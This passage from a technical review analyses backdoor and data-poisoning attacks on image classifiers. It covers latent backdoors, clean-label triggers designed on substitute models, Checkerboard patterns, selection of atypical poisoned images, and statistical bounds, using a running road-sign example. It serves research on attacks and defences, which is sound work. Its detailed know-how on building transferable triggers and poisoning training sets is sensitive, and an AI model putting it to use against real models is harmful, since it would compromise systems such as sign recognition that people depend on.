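The practical tests changed where the attacker's target pictures came from but kept other conditions that a real attacker could not count on. The victim always used the infected teacher and always added the target class. Li lists the target class among the assumptions and also assumes that victims retrain only the last few layers.

In the practical tests, the attacker planted the backdoor in the last layer that the victim froze, so a victim who froze fewer layers than advised would retrain that layer. In the ideal face test, the attack stopped working altogether when the victim retrained the layers that carried the backdoor. When the victim instead froze one layer more than necessary, the attack still had a 100% success rate in the ideal tests on faces and irises.

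The published rates therefore apply only once several other conditions are met. As an invented example, if half of all potential victims used the infected teacher, half of those included the target and half of those followed the advice on freezing, a backdoor that worked every time would affect one potential victim in eight. The paper doesn't estimate the real fractions. An attacker who releases a popular teacher can tolerate low odds, because a single infected model may have many students.

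Finally, software inserted the trigger into the image file, always with the same position, colours and sharpness. The trigger was in the bottom right corner of the picture, where a real sticker could not always go. If a round speed-limit sign exactly filled the frame, about six-sevenths of the square trigger would lie outside the sign. A sticker on the sign would have to go somewhere else, and the 2019 tests did not try that. The phone in the road-sign test photographed clean stop signs for the attacker's training data, but never a trigger.

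### Later models

These results come from models that were small even for 2019, especially the digit and road-sign networks. Later research often uses larger or differently trained teachers. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), for example, tests a backdoor attack on four pre-trained models, including ViT, which uses the transformer design best known from language models, and CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text. That attack must survive 20 rounds of further training on the victim's data. It is unclear how well phone photographs or headshots would substitute for the victim's pictures in such models. A model trained on a wide range of pictures might give similar features to the same stop sign from two cameras, which would help the attacker, but the 2019 experiments can't show whether it does.

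In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the latent backdoor, seven other attacks and 14 defences on an open platform. They built it partly because earlier papers had used different triggers, datasets and networks, which made it hard to compare attacks such as the latent backdoor and the earlier TrojanNN. The platform allows researchers to test the latent backdoor under the same conditions as the other attacks. Pang, Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by whether they can change the network's design, optimise the trigger, survive further training and adapt to defences, but not by the source of the attacker's data. Jin and colleagues also used the latent backdoor in their 2026 tests on aerial photographs, but nobody seems to have published a repetition of the three practical tests of 2019.

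### How to isolate the effect of source

A better experiment would vary only the target pictures. It would use one student task, such as the 17 American road signs, and keep the auxiliary data, teacher, frozen layers, trigger position and attack-time inputs the same. For each of several target classes, the researchers would build backdoors using one, three, ten and thirty pictures from the victim's own source, then do the same with phone photographs. This would separate the effect of the pictures' source from the effect of their number.

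Ideally, each phone photograph would be paired with one of the same sign, taken on the same day with the victim's type of camera. Otherwise the phone pictures might show newer signs or better weather, and the experiment would measure the effects of those differences too. Researchers could also process the victim's pictures to look like phone pictures, which would change the image quality but not the content.

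The researchers should measure more than the success rate. For every triggered image, they could record how much higher the student scores the target than the next most likely class, which would show a shrinking margin even while the success rate was still 100%. They should also count how often a student of a clean teacher assigns triggered images to the target, to replace the rough correction for lucky guesses with a measurement. Finally, they should check whether the student recognises the attacker's clean pictures, since the truck experiment suggests that this predicts success better than the name of the source does.

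Such an experiment would need many more runs than the original. If single pictures again succeed about 70% of the time, and each either works or fails completely, detecting a ten-point difference between sources with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 330 pictures from each source. Detecting the three-point difference that Yao and colleagues observed would take about 3,700 from each. Pairing the pictures could reduce these numbers, because two pictures of the same sign would tend to succeed or fail together.

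Jia and colleagues have already done something similar for auxiliary data. They attacked the same pre-trained model with 10,000 pictures from its training set, 10,000 new pictures of the same kind, or 10,000 photographs of food, and kept the target picture the same. Replacing the new pictures with food lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 13.3 points, depending on the victim's task. The experiment is small, with only a few tasks and one target class in each, but the loss can be attributed to the auxiliary data much more confidently than any loss in the 2019 pairs can be attributed to the target data.

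## Designing a trigger on a substitute model trained on other images

In the practical tests of 2019, the attacker's pictures of the target came from a different source than the victim's training data. An attacker may instead have images of the target class from the data the victim will train on, but none of the victim's other classes. For example, someone who enrols in a face-recognition system submits photographs of their own face, but never sees the other users' photographs and may not know who those users are.

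This attacker slips a few poisoned images into the victim's training set instead of releasing a teacher model. The victim usually trains a network from scratch, so the attacker and victim share no frozen layers. The attacker has to design the trigger on a substitute model trained on whatever images are available, and the attack works only if the trigger transfers, meaning it also works on the victim's model.

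### Why clean-label attacks needed every class

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a network can learn to classify them from their ordinary content instead of the trigger. Earlier attackers used images from the other classes to make the network rely more on the trigger. Turner and colleagues altered images to make them harder to recognize, but to do this to a bird, they needed a model also trained on other classes, such as planes and frogs. Their second method blended classes with an image generator, which also had to be trained on all of them.

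Two later attacks have the same requirement. Hidden Trigger alters a target-class picture until its features resemble those of a triggered picture from another class, so the attacker needs pictures from that other class and, for the best results, a feature extractor trained on all classes. Sleeper Agent alters target-class pictures so that training on them changes the model's weights much as training on mislabelled triggered pictures would. The attacker needs a model trained on all classes to compute these alterations.

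Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, argue that earlier attackers needed accurate knowledge of the other classes because they picked an arbitrary trigger, such as a coloured square, that has nothing to do with the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead look for a pattern already associated with the target class, and they argue that an attacker can find one without that knowledge.

### A pattern that points into the class

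The attacker first trains the substitute on auxiliary data, which are public images of the same general kind as the victim's but with different class labels. This teaches the substitute features that are useful for most pictures. Five more rounds of training on the target examples then teach it what distinguishes the target class. With the substitute's weights fixed, the attacker searches for the pattern

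δ* = the δ that minimises Σₓ ℓ( Fₛ(x + δ), t ), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x ranges over the target examples, t is the target label, Fₛ(x + δ) is the substitute model's output for the altered image, and ℓ is the ordinary training loss. The pattern δ covers the whole image and changes each colour value by at most ε. The experiments used ε = 16 out of 255, which is faint enough that the image still shows the same thing.

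The pictures used in the search already show birds and carry the label "bird", but the loss can still fall if the substitute becomes more confident. The search therefore finds the change that makes the birds look even more typical. The same pattern has to work for all the examples, so it can't rely on the details of any single picture. The attacker adds it to a few target pictures and leaves their labels alone. Once the victim has trained the model, the attacker adds a version three times as strong to any picture that they want the model to call a bird.

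Zeng and colleagues attribute the transfer to the direction of this pattern. The pattern points towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mainly on where the target examples lie and less on a particular model's boundaries.

As a simple example, suppose two numbers describe each image, and a model separates two classes by a straight line halfway between their averages. The change that raises the target's score fastest then runs from the other class's average towards the target's. This direction is μₜ − μᵥ for the victim's model and μₜ − μₐ for the substitute, where μₜ is the average of the target class, μᵥ that of the victim's other class and μₐ that of the auxiliary class. Both arrows end at μₜ and differ only in where they start.

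With stop signs at (6, 2) and speed-limit signs at (0, 2), the victim's direction is (6, 0). An attacker with an auxiliary class at (1, 0) would get the direction (5, 2), and a step of a given length that way has 93% of the effect of the same step in the victim's direction. With an auxiliary class at (6, 9), the direction would be (0, −7), and the step would have no effect. Genuine target examples give the attacker the correct end point, but the auxiliary images still have to give a starting point in roughly the right region. This is only a rough guide, because real networks draw curved boundaries and the victim's network also trains on the pattern. It does suggest that auxiliary images can show different things from the victim's images if they are the same kind of image.

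### Three pairs of datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on three collections, including PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The auxiliary data included CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, and Caltech-256, a set of object photographs.

| Victim data | Auxiliary data | Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (model without backdoor) |
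|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Bird | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 95.20% (95.59%) |
| PubFig | CelebA | Miley Cyrus | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 93.28% (93.64%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | Bullfrog | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 64.65% (64.82%) |

With the same number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the attack of Turner and colleagues reached only 3.21%, although it had access to every class. On Tiny-ImageNet, none of seven competing attacks passed 4%, including two that used false labels. These attacks normally use far more poisoned images, so the results show that the new trigger needs few of them, but are little evidence of how well the competing attacks work with their usual number.

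A further test left out the extra training on target examples, so the substitute was trained only on Tiny-ImageNet. The attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 85.88% of triggered images. One round of training on the victim's bird images raised this to 90.61% and five rounds to 97.36%, but fifteen rounds lowered it to 83.80%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that after too much of this training, the substitute is already so confident about the target examples that the search for a trigger has little left to improve.

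The attack that reached 85.88% still used victim data. The substitute model was trained without any, but the search for the pattern ran over birds from CIFAR-10, and the poisoned images were also CIFAR-10 birds. In all three tests the target examples came from the victim's own dataset. That is a fair assumption for a user who enrols their own face, but not for an outsider who has to photograph stop signs.

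The classes are also less separate than they sound. Tiny-ImageNet has bullfrogs and CIFAR-10 has frogs. Tiny-ImageNet also has geese and albatrosses, so a substitute trained on it alone learns a good deal about birds. In two of the three pairs, both collections contain everyday photographs, and in the third, both contain celebrity portraits. By the argument about arrows, these conditions favour the attack.

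The substitute's architecture mattered less than its quality. Three network designs were tested as both substitute and victim, and the attack's success rate was above 97% in seven of the nine combinations. The two lowest rates, 82.05% and 87.82%, came from an EfficientNet-B0 substitute, and in the second case the victim was also EfficientNet-B0. GoogLeNet was the best substitute and also the most accurate of the three at ordinary classification.

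### Knowing only the name of the class

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DFB*, designed a trigger without the victim's target examples. Their attacker knows, for instance, that the victim's classifier will recognise frogs, and collects frog pictures from elsewhere. These were tree frogs from Tiny-ImageNet in the test on CIFAR-10, and frogs from CIFAR-10 in the test on Tiny-ImageNet. For TSRD, a collection of Chinese road signs, the attacker used German signs for a speed limit of 30.

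Ma and colleagues write that the attacker's and victim's datasets share no classes, but a Chinese and a German speed-limit sign belong to the same class for most purposes. As in the practical scenario of 2019, the attacker has target data from a different source, but uses it to poison a training set rather than a teacher model.

The trigger works in the opposite way to Narcissus's. A substitute model learns to distinguish the look-alikes from all other auxiliary images, and a second network learns to produce a faint pattern that hides whatever makes the look-alikes recognisable. Turner and colleagues' distortions have the same aim.

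With a single fixed pattern, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 (50 poisoned images), 77.8% on Tiny-ImageNet (25 images) and 73.4% on the Chinese signs (20 images). Turner and colleagues' attack, which could use the victim's data, reached 16.3%, 0.8% and 2.4% in the same tests. Ma and colleagues did not test their attack with the victim's frog or sign images instead of look-alikes, so it is unknown how much using look-alikes lowers the success rate.

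In one control experiment, they poisoned the Chinese road signs with a trigger made from Tiny-ImageNet's photographs. The result could have shown how much the kind of image matters, but their description is ambiguous. They report "no significant effect", which could mean that the trigger failed or that the change of source did no harm. Their next sentence contrasts this with a change that lowered the success rate, which favours the second reading but doesn't settle the point.

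"Data-free" in the paper's title describes only the design of the trigger. The experiments added the trigger to pictures in the victim's target class, and one version of the attack computed a separate trigger for each picture.

### Choosing the pictures instead of the pattern

An attacker who supplies the pictures for one class must also choose which of them to poison. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study this kind of attacker, such as someone who provides pictures of a plant that grows only in their region. The attacker has the victim's real examples of the target class but knows nothing about the other classes, the architecture or the training procedure.

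Nguyen and colleagues used three triggers from earlier attacks: a small patch, a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, and a faint wave of light and dark stripes. They put these triggers on the least typical pictures, which are hard for a network to recognise by their content. Most earlier attackers had chosen pictures at random.

The attacker needs a way to find atypical pictures in the target class without seeing the other classes. One method uses features from a public pre-trained model to compute the average distance between each picture and its 50 nearest neighbours in the target class. The other trains a substitute model on the target-class pictures together with Tiny-ImageNet and selects the target-class pictures with the highest loss. The table gives attack success rates on a ResNet-18 victim when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class.

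| Victim data | Trigger | Random pictures | Chosen with a pre-trained model | Chosen with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 45.0% | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended picture | 37.6% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Stripes | 60.5% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| German road signs | Patch | 5.8% | 10.9% | 5.8% |
| German road signs | Blended picture | 41.5% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| German road signs | Stripes | 48.1% | 57.1% | 47.6% |

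The substitute raised the success rate by 25 points on average on CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble Tiny-ImageNet's, but by less than half a point on road signs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvements on road signs as consistent, but when the victim used another architecture, VGG19, choices made with the substitute did worse than random ones with all three triggers. A substitute that treated all of Tiny-ImageNet as a single class did somewhat better on road signs, with success rates of 50.1% for the blended picture and 51.7% for the stripes on ResNet-18.

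This is the clearest sign so far that auxiliary images can be too different from the victim's to help much. It isn't conclusive, because the road-sign dataset also has more classes, of very unequal size, and the attacker poisoned fewer images in total. Features from the pre-trained model, which had also learned mostly from ordinary photographs, lost less of their benefit, with an average gain of 7 points on road signs compared with 27 on CIFAR-10.

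Nguyen and colleagues also compared their attacker with one who has all of CIFAR-10 and uses a model trained on it to find the hardest pictures. That attacker reached 87.6% with the patch, 58.2% with the blended picture and 80.8% with the stripes. Their own attacker, who lacks the other nine classes and chooses pictures with a pre-trained model, reached 91.7%, 52.9% and 80.6%. (The paper's comparison lists 66.45% for the blended picture, but in its main results that figure belongs to an attack with twice as many poisoned images.) Lacking nine of the ten classes therefore lowered the result by about 5 points with the blended picture and caused no measurable loss with the other two triggers.

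The attack was somewhat less successful when the attacker had fewer images of the target class. With the striped trigger and half as many poisoned images as in the table, the success rate was 76.4% for an attacker who could choose from the whole class, 70.7% for one with half of it and 68.9% for one with a fifth.

### Separating images from architecture

A substitute usually differs from the victim's model in both its training images and its architecture, as in the CINIC-10 test of Turner and colleagues. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by defining three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has images from the victim's distribution and the same architecture. A gray-box attacker has such images but a different architecture, and a black-box attacker has neither such images nor the same architecture. Comparing gray-box with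 black-box attacks therefore shows how much using other images weakens the attack.

Their trigger, called Eminence, needs no pictures of the target class for its design. The attacker looks for a faint pattern that minimises the average of

‖ h(T(xᵢ)) − h(T(xⱼ)) ‖

over pairs of different images xᵢ and xⱼ, where T adds the pattern and h gives the substitute's features. A triggered car and a triggered frog then look much the same to the substitute. The latent backdoor also pulled triggered images together, but towards the features of the target. Here they only have to meet somewhere, preferably in a sparsely populated region between the classes, and the labels on the poisoned images teach the victim's model which class that region belongs to.

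The attack used very few poisoned images, about 5 on CIFAR-10. On convolutional networks, the older and most common design for image classifiers, the black-box success rate was at least 99.0% in every test. These rates are too close to 100% to show a modest loss of effectiveness.

In another set of tests, the gray-box and black-box attackers designed their triggers on a convolutional substitute, ResNet-34, while the victims used three kinds of transformer. The 18 comparisons covered three datasets, with both dirty and clean labels. The success rate fell by an average of 4.5 points from white-box to gray-box, and by another 1.3 points from gray-box to black-box. The largest drop from gray-box to black-box was 5 points, from 96.0% to 91.0% in a clean-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet. On these figures, using a different architecture from the victim's reduced the success rate over three times as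 much as using different images.

The significance of that comparison depends on how much the attacker's images differed from the victim's. Feng and colleagues define the black-box attacker as one who lacks the victim's data, but in describing their experiments they explain the black-box case only as deliberately using different architectures for the substitute and victim models. A loss of 1.3 points would be impressive if the attacker had used X-rays, but much less so if the attacker had used another set of everyday photographs.

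A second reason for caution is that the clean and backdoored models may have differed in more than the poisoned images. Feng and colleagues state that their attack lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point, but their convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Ten or so poisoned images among 100,000 are unlikely to cause a drop that large.

The number of auxiliary images affected the success rate more than their source did. The rate was about 90% to 92% when the auxiliary set was 5% as large as the victim's training data, and at least 99.5% when it was 15% to 20% as large.

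### A trigger computed without images

In *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker designs the trigger without a substitute model, knowing only that the victim classifies natural images. Neighbouring pixels in such images usually have similar brightness. A pattern that breaks this rule everywhere should stand out from the content of any photograph, which makes it easy for a network to learn.

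To turn this into mathematics, Yang and colleagues start from a quantity that does depend on data:

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the pattern and Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, which records how much they vary and how strongly they vary together. The quantity is large when the pattern changes an image in ways that photographs seldom vary. Since the attacker can't compute Σ, Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with the general rule about neighbouring pixels, and they restrict the pattern to brightness. The task is then to choose a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 for every pixel so as to maximise

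λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of pixels that are side by side or one above the other, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are any positive numbers. (In this formula Σ is a sum again.) No difference can be larger than 2 and no square gᵢ² larger than 1. A checkerboard of 1 and −1 reaches both limits everywhere, so no pattern can beat it, and only the same board with its colours swapped does equally well. The attacker adds a faint version of it to some pictures of the target class.

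On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave a success rate of 95.72%, and one gave 74.41%. The rate was 96.39% with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-100 and 100% with 20 on an eight-class version of CelebA. On 100 classes from ImageNet, it was 83.76% with 520 poisoned images and a somewhat stronger pattern. Models trained on clean data assigned at most 5.20% of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the high success rates depended on the poisoned images.

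Yang and colleagues also tested whether having all the data would help an attacker. They estimated Σ from the entire CIFAR-10 training set and searched for the best brightness pattern. The result looked like a slightly irregular checkerboard and reached 93.48%, about 2 points less than the pattern computed from no data. They suggest that errors in estimating and inverting such a large matrix may explain the irregularities. When they allowed the full-data pattern to use colour as well, the rate dropped to 10.23%, so restricting the pattern to brightness made far more difference than access to the victim's images.

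The attack was weaker on transformers trained from scratch. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 50.23% and 35.77% of the time on two such models, and with 100 images the rates rose to 76.06% and 53.58%. The attacker also needs images to poison, which in these tests came from the victim's target class. In the ImageNet test, the 520 poisoned images made up 40% of that class. An attacker who can compute the trigger may still find it hard to control so much of the victim's data.

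### The same attack in four papers

Later researchers have used Narcissus as a baseline, and the success rates reported for it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim vary widely. Zeng and colleagues reported 97.36% with 25 poisoned images, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 56.16% with the same number. Feng and colleagues reported 39.1% in a comparison where the usual budget was 5 images. Yang and colleagues measured 0.53% with 20 images, a fainter pattern and no strengthening of the trigger at attack time. Strengthening the trigger by half raised the rate only to 0.97%.

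The attacker knew essentially the same amount about the data each time, but the budget, the strength of the pattern, the training details and the particular images differed. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, changing only the images raised Narcissus's success rate from 13.06% with 25 typical images to 89.65% with 25 atypical ones.

These swings are many times larger than any loss that the four papers attribute to missing or foreign data. The loss from foreign data can therefore be measured only by comparisons within one set-up, not by subtracting a "practical" attacker's success rate in one paper from an "ideal" attacker's in another. In the few such comparisons that exist, the loss is about 11 points for a substitute that never saw the target class, and 5 points or less for most other gaps in the attacker's auxiliary data.

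## Poisoned images that do not resemble the victim's data

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker poisoned images from the victim's own collection. Even the Narcissus attack, which designs its trigger on other images, adds it to bird images from the victim's dataset, CIFAR-10. A contributor who has only phone photographs must poison those instead. The carmaker's network then trains on dashcam frames without stickers and phone photographs with them. At attack time, it receives a dashcam frame with a sticker, a combination missing from its training data.

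### One poisoned source among several

Ziqiang Li, Hong Sun and colleagues study this problem in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*. In their scenario, the victim has a small private collection of images and adds others from several online sources, one of which the attacker controls. The attacker sees neither the private collection nor the other sources, and knows nothing about the model except roughly which classes it will recognise. Li and colleagues call such attacks data-constrained, whether the attacker's images are limited in number, classes or domains.

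A number-constrained attacker has few images, but they are otherwise like the victim's. A class-constrained attacker may have images from only one class. If that is the target class, the attack is clean-label; otherwise, the attacker gives the images false labels. For a domain-constrained attacker, the domain rate is the share of poisoned images that come from the same domain as the attack-time inputs. In the carmaker example, a domain rate of 1 means every poisoned image is a dashcam frame, and a rate of 0 means every one is a phone photograph.

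Li and colleagues first tested three triggers on CIFAR-10: a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, a picture blended into the image at 15% strength, and a faint pattern computed on a model trained on the victim's whole training set. They used ImageNet images as the out-of-domain data. In the tests of classes and domains, the attacker poisoned 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. Attack success fell when the attacker had fewer images, fewer classes or a lower domain rate, and it dropped most for the blended picture. The computed pattern still worked fairly well with few images, but a constrained attacker could not have made it, because computing it required the victim's training set.

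Li and colleagues' "domain" tests usually changed the content of the images, although by their definition two domains should show the same class, like the cars in CIFAR-10 and the cars in ImageNet. In the main experiments, they took the attacker's images from ImageNet classes outside the 50 in ImageNet-50, one of their victim datasets. When the victim trained on ImageNet-50, the attacker's images therefore came from the same large collection but showed different classes. When the victim trained on CIFAR images, the attacker's images differed in source and usually in content too.

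### Why another domain hurt less than missing classes

In a test on aerial photographs, the attack succeeded less often when the poisoned pictures came from only one class. The victim trained on 1,050 pictures from UC Merced, which has 21 classes such as beaches, harbours and runways, and the attacker poisoned 5% of them. When the poisoned pictures came from all classes, the patch succeeded on 91.6% of triggered images and the blended picture on 79.8%. When they all came from one class other than the target, the rates fell to 69.2% and 32.9%. The attacker had the same number of pictures from the same source in both cases, so the drops of 22 and 47 points came from the lack of other classes.

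On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared two attackers who each had 1,000 poisoned images. The attacker whose images all came from outside the victim's domain consistently did better than the one whose images all came from a single CIFAR-10 class. Li and colleagues attribute this to variety, because the outside images could be drawn from hundreds of ImageNet classes.

The comparison is therefore between varied foreign images and uniform familiar ones. It does not show that an attacker with a thousand phone photographs of one yield sign would do well, because those images would be both foreign and uniform. Li and colleagues combined handicaps in two tests on CIFAR-100. In one, the attacker had 500 poisoned images of a single class, half of them from the victim's domain. In the other, the 500 images covered three classes, and a quarter came from the victim's domain. Li and colleagues ran both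 tests mainly to check that the remedies described below still helped, and the remedies did.

Later research has deliberately sought variety in the poisoned images. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* uses a public pre-trained model to choose images that cover a wide range of features, then adds the trigger and false labels. But that attacker chooses from the complete clean training set, so we cannot tell from this method how far variety makes up for using images from a different source than the victim's data.

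### Entanglement

Li and colleagues attribute all these losses to what they call entanglement. Training strengthens every feature that helps to predict a label, and the trigger is only one of the features the poisoned images share. If they all show runways, the network can tie the target label partly to the trigger and partly to runways. At attack time the trigger appears on images of beaches and harbours, which lack the runways that the network partly relied on.

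They offer three observations in support. With equal numbers of poisoned images, the attack worked best when the attacker had images of all classes, less well with one mislabelled class, and worst with only the target class. Entanglement would produce this order because only images of all classes contain the same mix of content as the attack-time inputs. Images of the target class also have the usual clean-label problem that their content already predicts their label.

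The patch and the blended picture worked about equally well when the data was unrestricted, but the patch worked much better when it was restricted. Li and colleagues argue that a network has more trouble separating a blended picture from the ordinary content of photographs because the two are similar. This is plausible, but the two triggers also differ in size, strength and position, any of which could matter.

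The last observation comes from heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a backdoored network's decisions. The maps differed considerably between images with the same patch. If the network had relied on the patch alone, every map should have been centred on it. The maps suggest that the network also used other features, but they can't show how much this lowered the success rate.

### A linear example

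An invented example shows how a look shared by the poisoned images can weaken a trigger. Suppose a linear model scores each image, and a positive score means "stop". Other signs score −1. The attacker adds a trigger of strength 1 to phone photographs of these other signs and labels them "stop", so training must raise their score to +1. The phone camera also gives the photographs a shared look, which shifts their features by a distance s at right angles to both the trigger and the content of the signs.

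Let w₁ be the weight that training gives to the trigger and w₂ the weight that it gives to the phone look. The poisoned images reach a score of +1 when

w₁ + s·w₂ = 2

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent on the squared error leads to the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is

w₁ = 2/(1 + s²) and w₂ = 2s/(1 + s²)

A dashcam frame with a sticker has the trigger but not the phone look. Its score is therefore

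−1 + 2/(1 + s²)

| Shift s | Share of the increase that comes from the trigger | Score of a dashcam frame with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | −0.6 |

The poisoned photographs score +1 in every row, so an attacker who tested the backdoor only on phone photographs would see it work perfectly, even when it failed on every dashcam frame.

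The same calculation shows why variety helps. Suppose the poisoned photographs come in m equally common kinds, each shifted by s in a different direction at right angles to the others. No single weight now covers all the shifts, so training relies more on the trigger, which is the one thing that the photographs share. The score becomes

−1 + 2/(1 + s²/m)

With s = 2, one kind of photograph gives −0.6, ten kinds give +0.43 and a hundred give +0.92. So a varied set of foreign images can work better than a uniform set from a source closer to the victim's data.

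Clean images can also remove the problem. If the carmaker's own data include correctly labelled phone photographs of other signs, training must keep their scores at −1. The phone look then adds nothing to the score, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 2, and a dashcam frame with the sticker scores +1 however large s is. In this example, a carmaker who collects pictures from many cameras to make the network more robust would repair the attacker's backdoor.

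In the aerial test, the victim's data also contained clean, correctly labelled pictures of the class that the attacker poisoned. Based on the linear example, there should have been no loss, but the actual loss was 22 or 47 points. One likely reason is that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can learn a combination such as "trigger on a runway", which clean pictures of runways do not contradict.

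### Recovering some of the loss

In the example, only the size of the shift relative to the trigger matters, so an attacker can weaken the other features of the poisoned images or strengthen the trigger. Li and colleagues use CLIP to do both. It can replace a model trained on the victim's data because it was trained on 400 million captioned images.

To weaken the other features, the attacker adds faint noise to each image before adding the trigger. They choose the noise δ that minimises

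‖ p(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C) ‖²

where C is the number of classes and p(x + δ) lists how well the altered image matches captions such as "a photo of a frog", with the scores scaled to add up to 1. The ideal result matches every caption equally well. The attacker needs the names of the classes for this, but no pictures of the classes they lack.

Li and colleagues also designed two triggers. One is a faint pattern that moves every image towards the caption of the target class. The other makes triggered images resemble one another, as Feng and colleagues' trigger does, and also moves each image away from its clean original.

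On CIFAR-100, with a small number of poisoned images from all classes, the new triggers succeeded on 98.4% and 98.8% of triggered images, compared with 87.8% for the patch and 82.5% for the blended picture. Clean accuracy stayed about the same. When the attacker had only the target class, the noise raised the patch's success rate by 187% and the blended picture's by 150%. These increases are relative, and no rate can exceed 100%, so the patch must have started below 35% and the blended picture below 40%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that clean-label attacks remained weak at low poisoning rates. Doubling the permitted strength of the alterations made the attacks much more effective but also made the alterations easier to see.

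The aerial photographs were a harder test because they look unlike most of CLIP's training images. The table gives attack success rates on these photographs. For the last column, Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version further trained on satellite images, and also computed the two new triggers using that version.

| Trigger | All classes, no noise | One class, no noise | One class, noise from CLIP | One class, noise from satellite CLIP |
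|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6% | 69.2% | 66.1% | 83.7% |
| Blended picture | 79.8% | 32.9% | 33.8% | 52.6% |
| Pattern aimed at the target | 86.0% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| Pattern that makes images alike | 89.8% | 58.5% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

Noise from ordinary CLIP helped only one of the four triggers by more than a point, and it slightly weakened the patch. Noise from the satellite version helped all four. A public model can thus replace some of the missing victim data, but it works better if it was trained on similar images. Even with noise from the satellite version, the patch worked better when the poisoned pictures came from all classes. It then succeeded on 95.2% of triggered images, 11.5 points more than when they came from one class.

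### What the statistical theories assume

Mathematical work on backdoors has mostly studied how strong a trigger must be, assuming that the images carrying it match the victim's. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's errors, based on the share of poisoned data, the length and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. For a trigger of a given length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least, because few clean images then lie near the triggered ones. If clean data do not vary in some direction, any trigger in that direction works, however faint. If they follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images.

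On this theory, separation from the clean data makes a backdoor succeed, and phone photographs lie further from the dashcam frames than a sticker alone would put them. But the theory doesn't show that this extra distance helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues define both the poisoned images and the attack-time inputs as X + η, where X is an image from the victim's distribution and η is the trigger. If the poisoned images are instead X + η + s, where s is the phone look, the proof covers attack-time inputs of that same form but not X + η, which is what the car's camera delivers.

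Their simulations use a method that predicts a label by averaging the labels of nearby training points. With a trigger of strength 1, a triggered dashcam frame lies at distance 1 from its clean original and at distance s from the poisoned image, which is the same triggered frame with the phone look added. The poisoned label therefore has the advantage only if s is less than 1, the same threshold as in the linear example. Because clean images greatly outnumber poisoned ones, the real threshold would usually be lower.

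Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how much stronger a trigger must be when the attacker can poison fewer images. They compared a linear model with a single artificial neuron that also responds to the square of a learned feature. Write π for the share of one class that the attacker poisons and α for the strength of the trigger. For small π, the strength needed to reach a given success rate is proportional to

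π^(−1/2) for the linear model and π^(−1/4) for the neuron that learns a feature

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the neuron. The neuron is easier to attack because its squared term acts as a detector for the trigger. In a test on bell-shaped clusters fitted to handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the neuron and 15% against the linear model.

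In both models the required strength is also proportional to 1/T, where T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, v is the direction of the trigger and Σ is again a covariance matrix. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard is based on the same quantity, which also gives the same best direction as Wang and colleagues' work. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers in directions of large variation need less strength, but their own formula implies the opposite.

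Their poisoned images and attack-time inputs also come from the same cluster. Extending the linear example suggests what would happen otherwise. Suppose the model can use only squared features and again finds the smallest weights that fit the poisoned images. Its detector then points along the combined direction of the trigger and the phone look, and a dashcam frame with the trigger scores

−1 + 2/(1 + s²)²

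At s = 0.5 the score is +0.28, compared with +0.6 for the linear model, and at s = 1 it is −0.5, compared with 0. A network that learns features might therefore be easier to backdoor with matching images but more sensitive to a mismatch. This is a guess from a toy model, but an experiment could test it by varying the share of poisoned images and their source together.

### When the unusual images are the trigger

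Poisoned images can look different from the victim's data without weakening the attack, as long as the attack-time inputs look different in the same way. This difference can even serve as the trigger, replacing the sticker. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used this idea against federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their private data and a server averages the results. An attacker who joins as a user fully controls their own training data but doesn't see anyone else's.

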